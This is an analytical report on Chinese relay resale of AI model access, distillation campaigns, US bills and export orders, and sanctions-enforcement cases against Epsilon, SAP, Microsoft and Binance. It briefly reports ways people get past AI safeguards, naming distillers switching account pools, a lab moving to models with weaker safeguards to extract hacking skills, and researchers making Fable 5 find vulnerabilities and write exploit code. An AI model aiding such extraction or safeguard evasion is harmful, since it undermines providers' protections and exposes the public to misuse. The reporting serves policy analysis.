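Qian, who described the supply chain behind China's relays, argues that the White House and Anthropic misread it. She says they treat the relays as a tool that a few AI labs designed to extract American models, when the labs are buying from a general market that also serves students, hobbyists and programmers. Uren agrees and calls the distillation campaigns an offshoot of that market.

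Anthropic's evidence largely supports Qian. In its February post, the company said the labs used "commercial proxy services", and the largest network it described also carried other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This looks more like several customers sharing a supplier than an operation built for one lab. Qian's criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to the White House, because Anthropic did describe a resale business.

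MiniMax is an exception because, according to Anthropic, it set up its own relay through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax built the relay to collect conversations.

The September report also adds support to a claim that Qian could not verify in May, that relays sell their customers' conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Customer checks could not have identified SenseTime, because it did not need an account to get the data. Martindale considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct campaigns.

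### Making the answers less useful

Since a banned distiller can move to new accounts, Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training and to block suspicious requests before Claude answers them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. Such measures can work even if Anthropic never learns who is behind an account. But Anthropic can measure only the collection it detects, so the figure would also improve if distillers got better at hiding. It may also leave out conversations that distillers buy.

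The safeguards can also push distillers to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which Zhipu employees thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

Defenses against distillation also affect honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false positives below 0.1%, but adds that Anthropic may charge for a legitimate request even if it blocks the answer. If the 0.1% is a share of requests, a developer whose software sends 2,000 a day could lose up to two a day. If a blocked request falls in the middle of a long automated task, the developer could lose much more than the price of that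 request.

### Bills to punish distillation

Anthropic can close accounts under its terms, but it wants the government to penalise the companies behind them. Export controls do not clearly cover distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

Two bills in Congress directly address distillation, aiming to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, dates from 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, the day before the White House memo. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the government to pass it.

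The Senate bill is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252). Republican Bill Hagerty introduced it on 5 August with Democrat Andy Kim and two other senators, one from each party. It went to the Banking Committee, and the official record listed no further action as of 20 November. In June, Hagerty and Kim had planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms found to be improperly accessing the output of American models. Unless Congress passes the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

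The choice of penalty also affects providers. The record for S. 5252 cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most OFAC sanctions. If the government put a lab on OFAC's main list, Anthropic could owe a penalty for serving the lab or its subsidiaries, even if they had used false names.

The Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, works through export controls, so it would more clearly restrict a lab's access to chips than to Claude. Zhipu was already on the list when, according to Anthropic, it ran its campaign. The department held off adding DeepSeek in June to avoid raising tensions with China. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the department had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. Uren thinks penalizing named companies is more promising than trying to dismantle the resale market,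 partly because Alibaba has shares listed in New York, but he doubts the administration will risk damaging relations with China.

A milder bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The guidance could help smaller providers without their own investigators recognise when thousands of inconspicuous accounts belong to one customer.

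## Software sold through distributors, and models sold through clouds and apps

A company that sells through a distributor may never learn who its final customers are, but US sanctions law can still hold it responsible for serving them. Three cases show how far this responsibility goes. Epsilon Electronics sold car stereos through a distributor in Dubai, SAP sold business software through partners in four countries, and Microsoft sold licences through resellers in Russia. Anthropic and OpenAI also reach many of their users indirectly, through cloud platforms and other companies' apps.

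### Car stereos bound for Iran

Epsilon, a Californian wholesaler, sent 39 shipments of car audio and video equipment, worth about $3.4 million, to Asra International in Dubai between 2008 and 2012. US rules forbid sending goods, technology or services to someone in a third country if the seller knows, or has "reason to know", that they are meant specifically for Iran. OFAC fined Epsilon $4,073,000 in 2014, and Epsilon sued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the case in *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. TREA, et al* (2017).

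Epsilon argued that OFAC had to prove the goods reached Iran. The court disagreed, reasoning that someone who posts a birthday card to a brother has sent it to him even if it hasn't arrived. Liability depended on what Epsilon had reason to know when it shipped the goods. The rule on indirect sales is therefore less strict than the rule on direct sales, under which OFAC can penalise a seller that had no reason to know of the violation.

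Epsilon also claimed that it was not responsible for goods that Asra put into its general stock before reselling them. The court found no such exception for a seller that has reason to know where the stock is going. It left open whether a seller is liable if it knows only that a distributor deals mostly with Iran, because the evidence suggested that Asra had sold nowhere else before 2012.

Much of that evidence was public. On its English-language website, Asra boasted of ten years in the Iranian market and listed only dealers in Iran. Epsilon had copied photos from that site into a gallery labelled "Iran" on its own website. A 2008 freight record showed a shipment from Epsilon's address to an Asra company in Tehran. The court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments.

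Epsilon sent the last five shipments in 2012, after OFAC had warned it in writing about the Tehran shipment. By then an Asra manager was emailing Epsilon about his plans to open a shop in Dubai and whether the equipment could stand the heat there. The emails may have been a cover story, or Epsilon may have believed the goods were for the shop. OFAC had not explained why it rejected the emails, so the court told it to reconsider those five shipments and the whole penalty. The five shipments were worth $35,629 but accounted for $1.25 million of the penalty because OFAC had judged them egregious.

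Judge Silberman agreed about the last five but would have sent back all 39. In its final notice, OFAC wrote that the evidence tended to show the goods "were sent to Iran", which left unclear whether OFAC thought it had to prove they arrived. The other two judges found the answer in OFAC's earlier notice of the charges. Silberman objected that courts review an agency's final decision, not its complaint. The ambiguity may have affected other sellers too, since a brief supporting Epsilon said most exporters had believed there was no violation unless the goods arrived in Iran.

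Epsilon settled for $1.5 million, 63% less than the original fine, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for September 13, 2018* (2018). The company had no compliance programme when it made the shipments, but it had since set one up and stopped dealing with Asra. A February 2012 contract limited Asra to countries where US law allowed sales, but Epsilon did not give it to OFAC in time, and it came too late to cover the first 34 shipments.

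### SAP's ignored audits

OFAC (2021) counted 190 apparent violations by SAP, worth about $3.7 million. They consisted of 13 sales of software licences, 169 sales of maintenance and updates, and eight cloud subscriptions. SAP's partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold the licences and maintenance to companies that passed the software on to users in Iran.

The Justice Department's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products* gives a much larger figure because it covers a longer period and counts each release of software or updates. SAP and its partners released software to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the software went to 14 companies that the partners knew were Iranian fronts. About 2,360 people in Iran also used SAP's cloud services.

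Epsilon had no direct contact with the people who bought its stereos in Iran. SAP, by contrast, could have looked up its customers' locations, because they downloaded its software from servers in the United States. Its own auditors warned in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 that it was not checking them, and its executive board learned of the problem in 2010. SAP did not start screening locations until 2015, although the American company that delivered its downloads could have done so years earlier.

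SAP had other warnings. Whistleblowers reported sales to Iranian front companies, and some partners advertised their Iranian business on their websites. Some SAP managers knew where the software was going, and staff once travelled to Iran to secure sales. The cloud subscriptions came from American companies that SAP had bought. SAP had found that these companies' sanctions controls were weak or missing, but let them keep operating separately.

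SAP reported itself and OFAC judged the case non-egregious, but OFAC still raised the penalty from a base of $1,316,157 to $2,132,174, citing the ignored audits as evidence of recklessness. The penalty was 58 cents per dollar of transactions, a higher rate than any self-reporting firm paid in the nine cases about online services. SAP did not have to pay it separately, because OFAC counted the more than $8 million SAP paid to the Justice and Commerce departments.

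SAP spent far more, over $27 million, on fixing the problems. It blocked downloads from embargoed countries, dropped partners that had sold to Iranian companies, and had an outside auditor review partners' proposed sales. It also hired more compliance staff and dismissed five employees. A separate settlement with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required SAP to complete three compliance audits in three years, according to the bureau's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021).

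### Microsoft's unknown customers in Russia

Microsoft's Russian subsidiary helped find customers and negotiate bulk deals, but a reseller signed the supply contract and collected the money. In some sales programmes, Microsoft did not get complete or accurate information about the final customer. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, worth $12.1 million; 1,252 of them fell under the sanctions on Russia and Crimea, and the rest involved Cuba, Iran and Syria.

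Microsoft also kept customers' names, addresses and tax numbers in different databases and did not combine them for screening. The screening missed companies at least half owned by people or entities on OFAC's sanctions list. It also missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, although many customers in Russia and China supplied their details that way. In several cases Microsoft did not promptly recheck existing customers after OFAC changed the list.

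After Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian oil and gas company, some Microsoft employees in Russia got around the screening by arranging orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym.

Microsoft found the violations in a review it began itself, reported them, and used more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to go through the correspondence. OFAC considered Microsoft reckless for missing the sales for seven years, but found no evidence that the company's American managers knew about them. OFAC halved the base penalty to about $2.98 million, or 25 cents per dollar of transactions. With a related export control settlement, Microsoft paid just over $3.3 million in total, according to BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to pay 3 million over alleged sanctions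 violations* quotes a spokesman who said the company took compliance very seriously and had disciplined the employees involved.

Customers had to activate the software through Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could later disable the licence keys of prohibited customers. Microsoft also cut the number of resellers in Russia and had a specialist team review the final customer before each service contract, until it suspended new sales there in 2022. It now screens customers continuously instead of only when they buy. Its investigators work in 16 foreign languages and have shared findings with a company that supplies sanctions lists to other sellers.

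### What counts as reason to know

| | Epsilon | SAP | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the seller could have used | Distributor's website, freight record | Download locations, audits, whistleblowers | Customer details in separate databases |
| Original fine or base penalty | $4.07 million | $1.32 million | $5.96 million |
| Settlement | $1.50 million | $2.13 million | $2.98 million |
| Change | −63% | +62% | −50% |

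A seller risks liability for sales to a distributor's customers if the seller's own records, or public information about the distributor, point to a prohibited destination. Evidence that a particular sale was meant for somewhere else can count in the seller's favour. Epsilon is the only court ruling among these cases, and it interprets the rules on Iran. SAP and Microsoft settled, and OFAC used "reason to know" as a ground for a higher penalty in Microsoft's case.

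Contract clauses did not lead OFAC to reduce any of the three penalties, though it faulted SAP for not imposing stronger compliance requirements on partners' sales and for not acting on its audit findings. Microsoft did act on its findings, which OFAC counted in its favor. OFAC also gave both companies credit for closing prohibited accounts and checking final customers more carefully.

In the SAP release, OFAC wrote that location screening is especially important where "engagement with the end-user is indirect", including when a company's customers pass its service on to other people. An AI provider that sells to the maker of a wrapper app is in this position. But the provider may see less than SAP did, because it usually sees only the app's server.

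If an app's website named only customers in Tehran and gave prices only in Iranian rials, a provider that sold model access to the app's maker would be in much the same position as Epsilon. If the app sold worldwide and had a few users in Iran, OFAC would find it harder to show that the provider had reason to know its service was meant specifically for Iran. An American app maker could still be liable for serving those users directly.

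### What providers require of apps and clouds

A provider has to rely on its contracts to keep ordinary users in China out of other companies' apps. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to build Claude into products for their own users. The customer and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported regions. The customer may not give access to people or countries under US sanctions.

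The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. If a third party sues Anthropic because one of the customer's users broke the usage policy, the customer has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Anthropic can also suspend a customer over what a single user does.

However, Anthropic's commercial terms do not require customers to verify their users' identities or locations. Customers must help Anthropic verify their own identities and how they use the service. They must also warn their users that Claude's answers may be wrong, but the terms do not require them to tell users about the regional rules.

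Anthropic says its usage policy also covers people who reach Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller, and the users of any product built on Claude. An app maker may have to pass on several companies' rules. The software company Knack lists nine policies from five companies for its AI support feature, and few of its customers' employees are likely to read them all. The policies include Anthropic's regional rules, Google's list of prohibited uses and Microsoft's code of conduct for OpenAI models on Azure.

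Cloud platforms have better records of their direct customers than of those customers' users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service identify the accounts behind requests. All four can link requests to an account, but Ansari calls this "not full regulatory KYC".

### Identifiers for end users

An app can help the provider tell the app's users apart by attaching an identifier to each request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends this but does not require it. The identifier should stay the same for each user and contain no personal information. An app can create one by hashing the user's email address, which always turns the same address into the same string of characters. For people who haven't logged in, the app can send a session identifier, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

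Identifiers let OpenAI block one person instead of everyone who uses the app. Without them, OpenAI can cut off the app maker's access to a model after repeated dangerous requests, usually after about seven days of warnings. OpenAI currently applies these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It says it cannot unblock an individual identifier, so an honest biologist blocked by mistake might permanently lose access through that app. The app's maker also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would normally get a new identifier.

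The identifier can pass through several companies. Vercel, which runs an AI gateway, forwards identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says forwarding also works when Claude runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The identifier therefore serves part of the same purpose as the names that banks must now include in cover payments, but it is optional and doesn't name anyone.

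OpenRouter combines the identifier the app supplies for each user with other information before sending it on. If the app supplies none, all its users share one identity, and a block caused by one of them can affect the whole account, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. Organisations can also register their users with OpenRouter, but deactivating a registered user does not stop that person's requests.

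### Should apps have to verify their users?

A provider could make identifiers compulsory, or go further and require apps to check where their users are or who they are.

| The app sends | What the provider could do | What it costs honest users and developers | What a dishonest app could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifier | Link one user's requests and block that user | The provider can build up a history of one person's requests | Give a blocked user a new identifier |
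| An identifier and a country | Refuse users in barred places | The app has to check locations and may turn away travellers | Report a permitted country |
| An identifier and the result of an ID check | Limit some models to verified people | Users hand over documents, and the developer pays for checks | Report checks it never made |

An identifier alone would do little to enforce Anthropic's regional or ownership rules. It shows that two requests came from the same account in an app, but not where the user lives or who employs them. It would help more against someone who splits a dangerous question across several requests, if all of them come from the same account.

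Hashing only partly protects privacy. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the app mixes in a secret value. If two apps hash the same address in the same way, the provider can connect that person's activity in both. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring the training of a model does not.

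ID checks would burden small developers most. If a check cost $2, an app with 10,000 free users would have to spend $20,000 before earning anything from them. Large companies could more easily afford this, and many already have systems for managing users. A provider could reduce the burden by requiring checks only for heavy users or for the most capable models, as BitPay asks for ID only above $3,000. Prohibited users could then avoid the checks, but they would have to limit their use or settle for less capable models.

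All of these measures depend on the app maker's honesty. Ansari concludes that most of the controls reviewed are reliable only when the company deploying the model cooperates. Even a legitimate app maker has mixed incentives. It benefits from helping OpenAI block a dangerous user if it would otherwise lose access for all its users. But it would lose a paying customer by reporting the location of a programmer in Shanghai who uses the app for ordinary work and causes it no trouble.

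The provider would therefore need some way to check what apps report. It could use an outside auditor, as SAP has for its partners' sales. It could also sign up for an app as a test customer and connect from a barred country, much as Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested company-formation firms.

Collecting users' locations would also create a legal risk. A provider that knows an app has users in Iran has reason to know that its service is reaching Iran, and OFAC faulted SAP for ignoring such data. Not asking for locations may not protect a provider either, because OFAC treated Microsoft's incomplete information about its final customers in Russia as a failure of the company's controls.

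## Binance and the profit in prohibited customers

Managers at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, knew it had prohibited customers and helped some of them stay, whereas SAP and Microsoft were slow to act on what they knew about theirs. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to US charges that included sanctions violations. Its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme.

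### Two groups that should not have met

Binance launched in 2017 and soon had many users in the United States and a significant number in embargoed places such as Iran. Its software matched buy and sell orders only by price and time, so it could pair a bitcoin seller in Chicago with a buyer in Tehran, even though sanctions prohibited the trade.

OFAC (2023) counted 1,667,153 apparent violations of this kind between August 2017 and October 2022. The trades were worth about $706 million, or $424 each on average. The Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* puts trades between US users and residents of Iran alone at more than $898 million, over a slightly shorter period. Neither agency's release explains why the Justice Department's figure is higher when it covers only Iran and a shorter period.

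Binance could have prevented nearly all these trades by removing either group. Its chief compliance officer argued in October 2019 that a "clean block" on Americans would minimize the OFAC risk. But Americans were the largest national group among its customers, and some traded in enormous volumes.

### The customers Binance kept

In June 2019 Binance announced a separate exchange for Americans, Binance.US, which was supposed to keep them off the main platform. Many of its biggest American customers stayed on the main platform. According to the Justice Department, executives including Zhao planned to help these "VIP" customers register new accounts in the names of offshore entities. Employees also phoned the customers and encouraged them to submit information suggesting they were outside the United States. FinCEN found that Binance told large US firms how to change their KYC details and use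 VPNs, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles.

Binance also planned to hint to other Americans how they could get around its block. When managers were discussing the notice that blocked users would see, Zhao wanted it to let people know what to do, "including using a VPN, without explicitly stating it". The idea came from Zhao, the chief executive, whereas support staff had given such advice at Exodus.

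In September 2018, Binance's chief compliance officer told his deputy that the company was serving users in sanctioned countries, though not publicly, and that Zhao knew and allowed it. The officer called the sanctions clause in Binance's terms of use "protective language" that Zhao did not want to enforce. Three months earlier, he had assured a financial institution that Binance used IP blocking to turn away business from sanctioned countries.

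Until August 2021, a customer could open a Binance account with only an email address, and existing customers could keep trading without identification until May 2022. OFAC says the exchange nevertheless identified users in sanctioned places from their phone numbers, documents and IP addresses. In 2019, an engineer repeatedly warned the operations manager that such users were still on the platform.

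Binance's rules also let customers who passed one check trade even if they failed another. Someone logged in from an embargoed place could trade if their identity documents came from a permitted country. The engineer noticed that someone who had failed the identity check could still trade by using a VPN to change their IP address. OFAC tells firms to compare these signals to find contradictions, but Binance let customers trade in spite of them.

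### What the customers were worth

OFAC estimated that Binance earned only low hundreds of thousands of dollars in operating income from trades between Americans and users in sanctioned places. According to the Justice Department, Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from all its US users over the same five years.

Large traders were worth more to Binance than the fees they paid. They provided liquidity, a ready supply of people willing to buy or sell, which lets everyone else trade quickly at a good price. Losing them would have made Binance less attractive to customers worldwide. Zhao also knew that some customers would leave if they had to identify themselves.

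OFAC settled the sanctions violations for $968.6 million, less than 0.2% of the legal maximum of about $592 billion. It cited Binance's cooperation, new controls and small earnings from the trades. Binance paid $1.37 per dollar of transactions, while BitPay paid $3.95 per dollar for conduct that OFAC did not consider egregious, so the penalty per dollar is a poor measure of how seriously OFAC regarded a case.

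The Justice Department's penalty was $4.32 billion: $2.51 billion in forfeited money and a $1.81 billion fine. FinCEN imposed a $3.4 billion penalty, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, also reached a settlement. These amounts overlap because the Justice Department agreed to credit about $1.8 billion towards the other agencies' settlements. OFAC counted all but $70 million of its penalty as paid once Binance had paid the Justice Department.

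The Justice Department's penalty alone, $4.32 billion, was about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion profit from US users. A company that compared only those two sums could expect to profit on average from keeping the customers if it thought its chance of paying the penalty was below 37% (1.6 divided by 4.32). This calculation leaves out the value of becoming the largest exchange, which would raise that threshold, and the risk of prison for managers, which would lower it.

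### Customers beneath other customers

Some of Binance's business customers were intermediaries with clients of their own. According to a complaint the CFTC filed in March 2023, an intermediary that passed Binance's checks and opened an account could create sub-accounts for its clients, who could then trade on Binance without going through those checks. FinCEN also faulted Binance for giving "Exchange Brokers" too much freedom, according to Compliance Cohort's *FinCEN Announces Settlement with Binance for BSA/AML Violations*.

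If an intermediary had 500 clients, Binance might have full documents for the intermediary and none for the clients who were trading. It could follow the orders in each sub-account without knowing who was behind them, much as OpenAI can follow a hashed identifier. Sub-accounts most closely resemble correspondent accounts that a foreign bank's customers can use directly, and the FATF has stricter expectations for those.

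An intermediary can bring in customers whom an exchange has never checked, even without formal sub-accounts. Suex, a cryptocurrency broker that did much of its business in Russia, traded for its customers through its own accounts at larger exchanges. In September 2021 it became the first cryptocurrency exchange sanctioned by OFAC. OFAC said that more than 40% of Suex's known transactions involved illicit actors, and that Suex had handled proceeds from at least eight kinds of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

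Investigators could trace some of Suex's business because payments into and out of exchanges appear on a blockchain, a public record of transactions. Trades between two Binance customers do not appear there because Binance records them only in its own ledger. Requests to an AI model leave no public record, so an outside investigator would have no similar way to find out what a relay's customers were doing.

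### Since the guilty pleas

Zhao resigned and agreed to pay a $50 million fine, as Reed Smith reports. In April 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison, although prosecutors had asked for three years. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, but the pardon did not cancel Binance's guilty plea. Binance's former chief compliance officer agreed to pay the CFTC $1.5 million, according to FindKnowDo's *Binance Settles Multiple Enforcement Actions*.

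Binance also had to accept independent monitors, who review its controls and recommend improvements. The Justice Department required one for three years, and FinCEN and OFAC required monitoring for five. Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor in September 2026, according to *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026).

Later reports raised doubts about whether the new controls worked. The Financial Times identified 13 suspicious accounts that had handled $1.7 billion since 2021 and found that suspicious accounts kept operating after the settlement, according to Comsure's *13 suspicious accounts totalling $1.7 billion since 2021* (2025). In September 2026, Manhattan prosecutors asked a court to let them seize $61 million in cryptocurrency. They alleged that Iran had laundered more than $1.5 billion in oil money through cryptocurrency and that two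 Chinese entities had moved oil proceeds through Binance accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *US moves to forfeit over $61 million in cryptocurrency* (2026).

The following month, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division confirmed to Bloomberg that the department was reviewing whether Binance had kept to its 2023 agreement. Prosecutors were also examining whether it had violated sanctions by failing to stop certain transactions. FintecDaily, a Chinese financial technology site that summarised the report, noted that nobody had accused Binance or its employees of wrongdoing and that the inquiry could end without charges. Binance said it was continually strengthening its controls and would cooperate. According to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*, a group of Senate Democrats has pressed the government for updates on its oversight, citing reports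 of sanctions evasion and of Binance's ties to members of the Trump administration.

If the allegation about the Chinese entities is correct, the failure could differ from the one in 2018. A Chinese company with genuine documents could pass identity and location checks and then move money for Iran. Binance might have missed the connection, or ignored it because the accounts were profitable. The settlement relied on internal messages that showed what managers knew and wanted, and no comparable messages from the recent period have become public.

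### Do AI providers face the same temptation?

An AI provider also earns fees from prohibited users, but it usually loses less by removing them, because its customers don't depend on one another the way traders do. A programmer in Shanghai who pays for Claude does not make it more useful to a programmer in Berlin.

The fees can be substantial. Binance's profit from US users averaged about $310 million a year. The Decoder estimated that Anthropic's ownership rule would cost it a similar amount, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, although that figure is revenue before costs. Anthropic gave up that revenue voluntarily and publicly. It could afford to, having since raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. The estimate covers only the business Anthropic expected to lose, not what it still earns from Chinese-owned customers it hasn't identified.

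Some prohibited users may cost a provider more than they pay. In the earlier example of a relay, a $200 monthly subscription yielded $3,000 of usage at API prices. The provider loses money on that account if it spends more than $200 on computing to answer the requests. The table assumes that computing costs either 10% or 30% of the API price, and that the provider keeps the whole fee when it closes an account.

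| Prohibited customer | Pays | Provider's gain or loss if costs are 10% of API price | If costs are 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company using $3,000 through the API | $3,000 | +$2,700 | +$2,100 |
| Relay using $3,000 on one subscription | $200 | −$100 | −$700 |
| Relay whose subscription is closed after a week, having used $700 | $200 | +$130 | −$10 |

The provider has a financial reason to close the relay's account under either assumption. But it has a financial reason to keep an API customer such as a Chinese-owned subsidiary that pays full price and causes no visible trouble. Anthropic's ownership rule targets that kind of customer, so the rule is a better test of Anthropic's willingness to lose money than its action against relays is.

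Providers also have a reason to turn away paying customers who might copy their models, a risk Anthropic cited when it announced the ownership rule. Another AI lab might pay a provider millions of dollars for its model's answers, then use them to take far more business from it later. Binance had no such worry about its users in Iran, who were not trying to build a rival exchange. But the risk of copying is little reason to exclude a Shanghai accountant who uses Claude for spreadsheets, and it matters less to a company that already publishes its models for anyone to download.

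An AI provider is therefore more likely to neglect its checks than to actively help prohibited customers, as Binance did. It could fail to check who owns its large API customers, or leave that check to a cloud platform that also profits from the sale. If those customers were ordinary Chinese firms, the provider would mainly risk embarrassment.

No court or regulator is publicly known to have found that a major AI provider wilfully helped prohibited users evade its controls. This is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate neglect from an honest failure. In 2023, OFAC published Binance's most damaging messages, which dated from 2018 and 2019, after an investigation gave it access to internal records.

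Employees may be able to expose such conduct sooner, and US law gives them a financial reason to. FinCEN can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful sanctions case with penalties above $1 million. For a penalty as large as OFAC's settlement with Binance, that would be between $97 million and $291 million. An employee could qualify for an award by reporting that an AI provider was serving customers in Iran, but not by reporting that it was keeping ordinary customers in Shanghai, because those sales would violate only the provider's own terms.

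## The US orders of 2026 on foreign access to models and computing

Selling model access to an ordinary company in Shanghai usually breaks the provider's terms but not federal law. For 18 days in June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. In November the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced a narrower rule on computing power rented to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

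### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking and went on general release. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched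 off both models for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. It later tested eight less capable models, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

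On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. As Mayer Brown explains, the exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but not Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic trained a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. None of these measures involves checking nationality. The department had first restricted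 who could use Fable 5, but it later accepted tighter limits on what the model would do for any user.

### What Anthropic knew about its users

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the complete shutdown to the order taking effect immediately and the company having "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The information the company normally receives is mostly about location, not citizenship. For example, a Canadian engineer in San Jose and the American at the next desk may share a network address and a company card.

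Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad much more quickly, but that would have left Fable 5 available to foreign citizens living in the United States, whom the order covered, and cut off Americans on business trips abroad.

Anthropic had been asking selected users for identity documents since April, but those records could not have shown whether every user was covered by the order either. It accepts driving licences, which US states also issue to foreign residents. A US passport proves citizenship, but many Americans do not have one. Mayer Brown writes that the order applied to any "foreign person", a term that excludes US permanent residents under the export regulations. Anthropic wrote of foreign nationals, which normally would include them. A Brazilian with a green card may therefore have been entitled to use Fable 5, even though her passport would have suggested otherwise.

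Business accounts would have been even harder, because Anthropic would have had to ask every corporate customer to sort its staff by citizenship, and every company with a product built on its models to do the same with its users. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and those companies deal with many of the customers directly.

The lack of a real-time citizenship check explains why Anthropic turned Fable 5 off for everyone on the first evening better than it explains why the model stayed off until 1 July. In the intervening weeks, Anthropic could have started to readmit Americans who showed a passport. It may have expected a quick reversal, since it called the order a misunderstanding, or decided that a citizenship check for so many people would take too long to build.

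The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A provider that recorded its users' nationality could respond to another order without suspending access for everyone, but it would have to collect citizenship data from many people whom no current rule excludes.

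### Is remote use of a model an export?

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department regularly sends these letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. It calls the June letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product previously free of export controls.

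The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed export doctrine. Under this doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country.

The department's legal position depends on the claims that the export rules control the model and that a foreigner who sends it a question receives an export.

Mayer Brown doubts the first. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter does not identify an item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. An earlier rule had covered the weights of some models (the numbers a developer sets in training), but the Trump administration never enforced it. If the June order controlled the models themselves, it was the first to do so.

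The second claim conflicts with BIS's long-standing view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. BIS took the same view of rented computing capacity. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the conditions for software were that the foreign user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Claude user seems to meet these conditions, since the weights stay on the server and the user receives only the model's answers.

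But an answer can itself be dangerous. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack on a power company's software for a foreigner, the government would have good reason to restrict that answer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have wanted to control such output rather than models in general. That narrower claim would not justify stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

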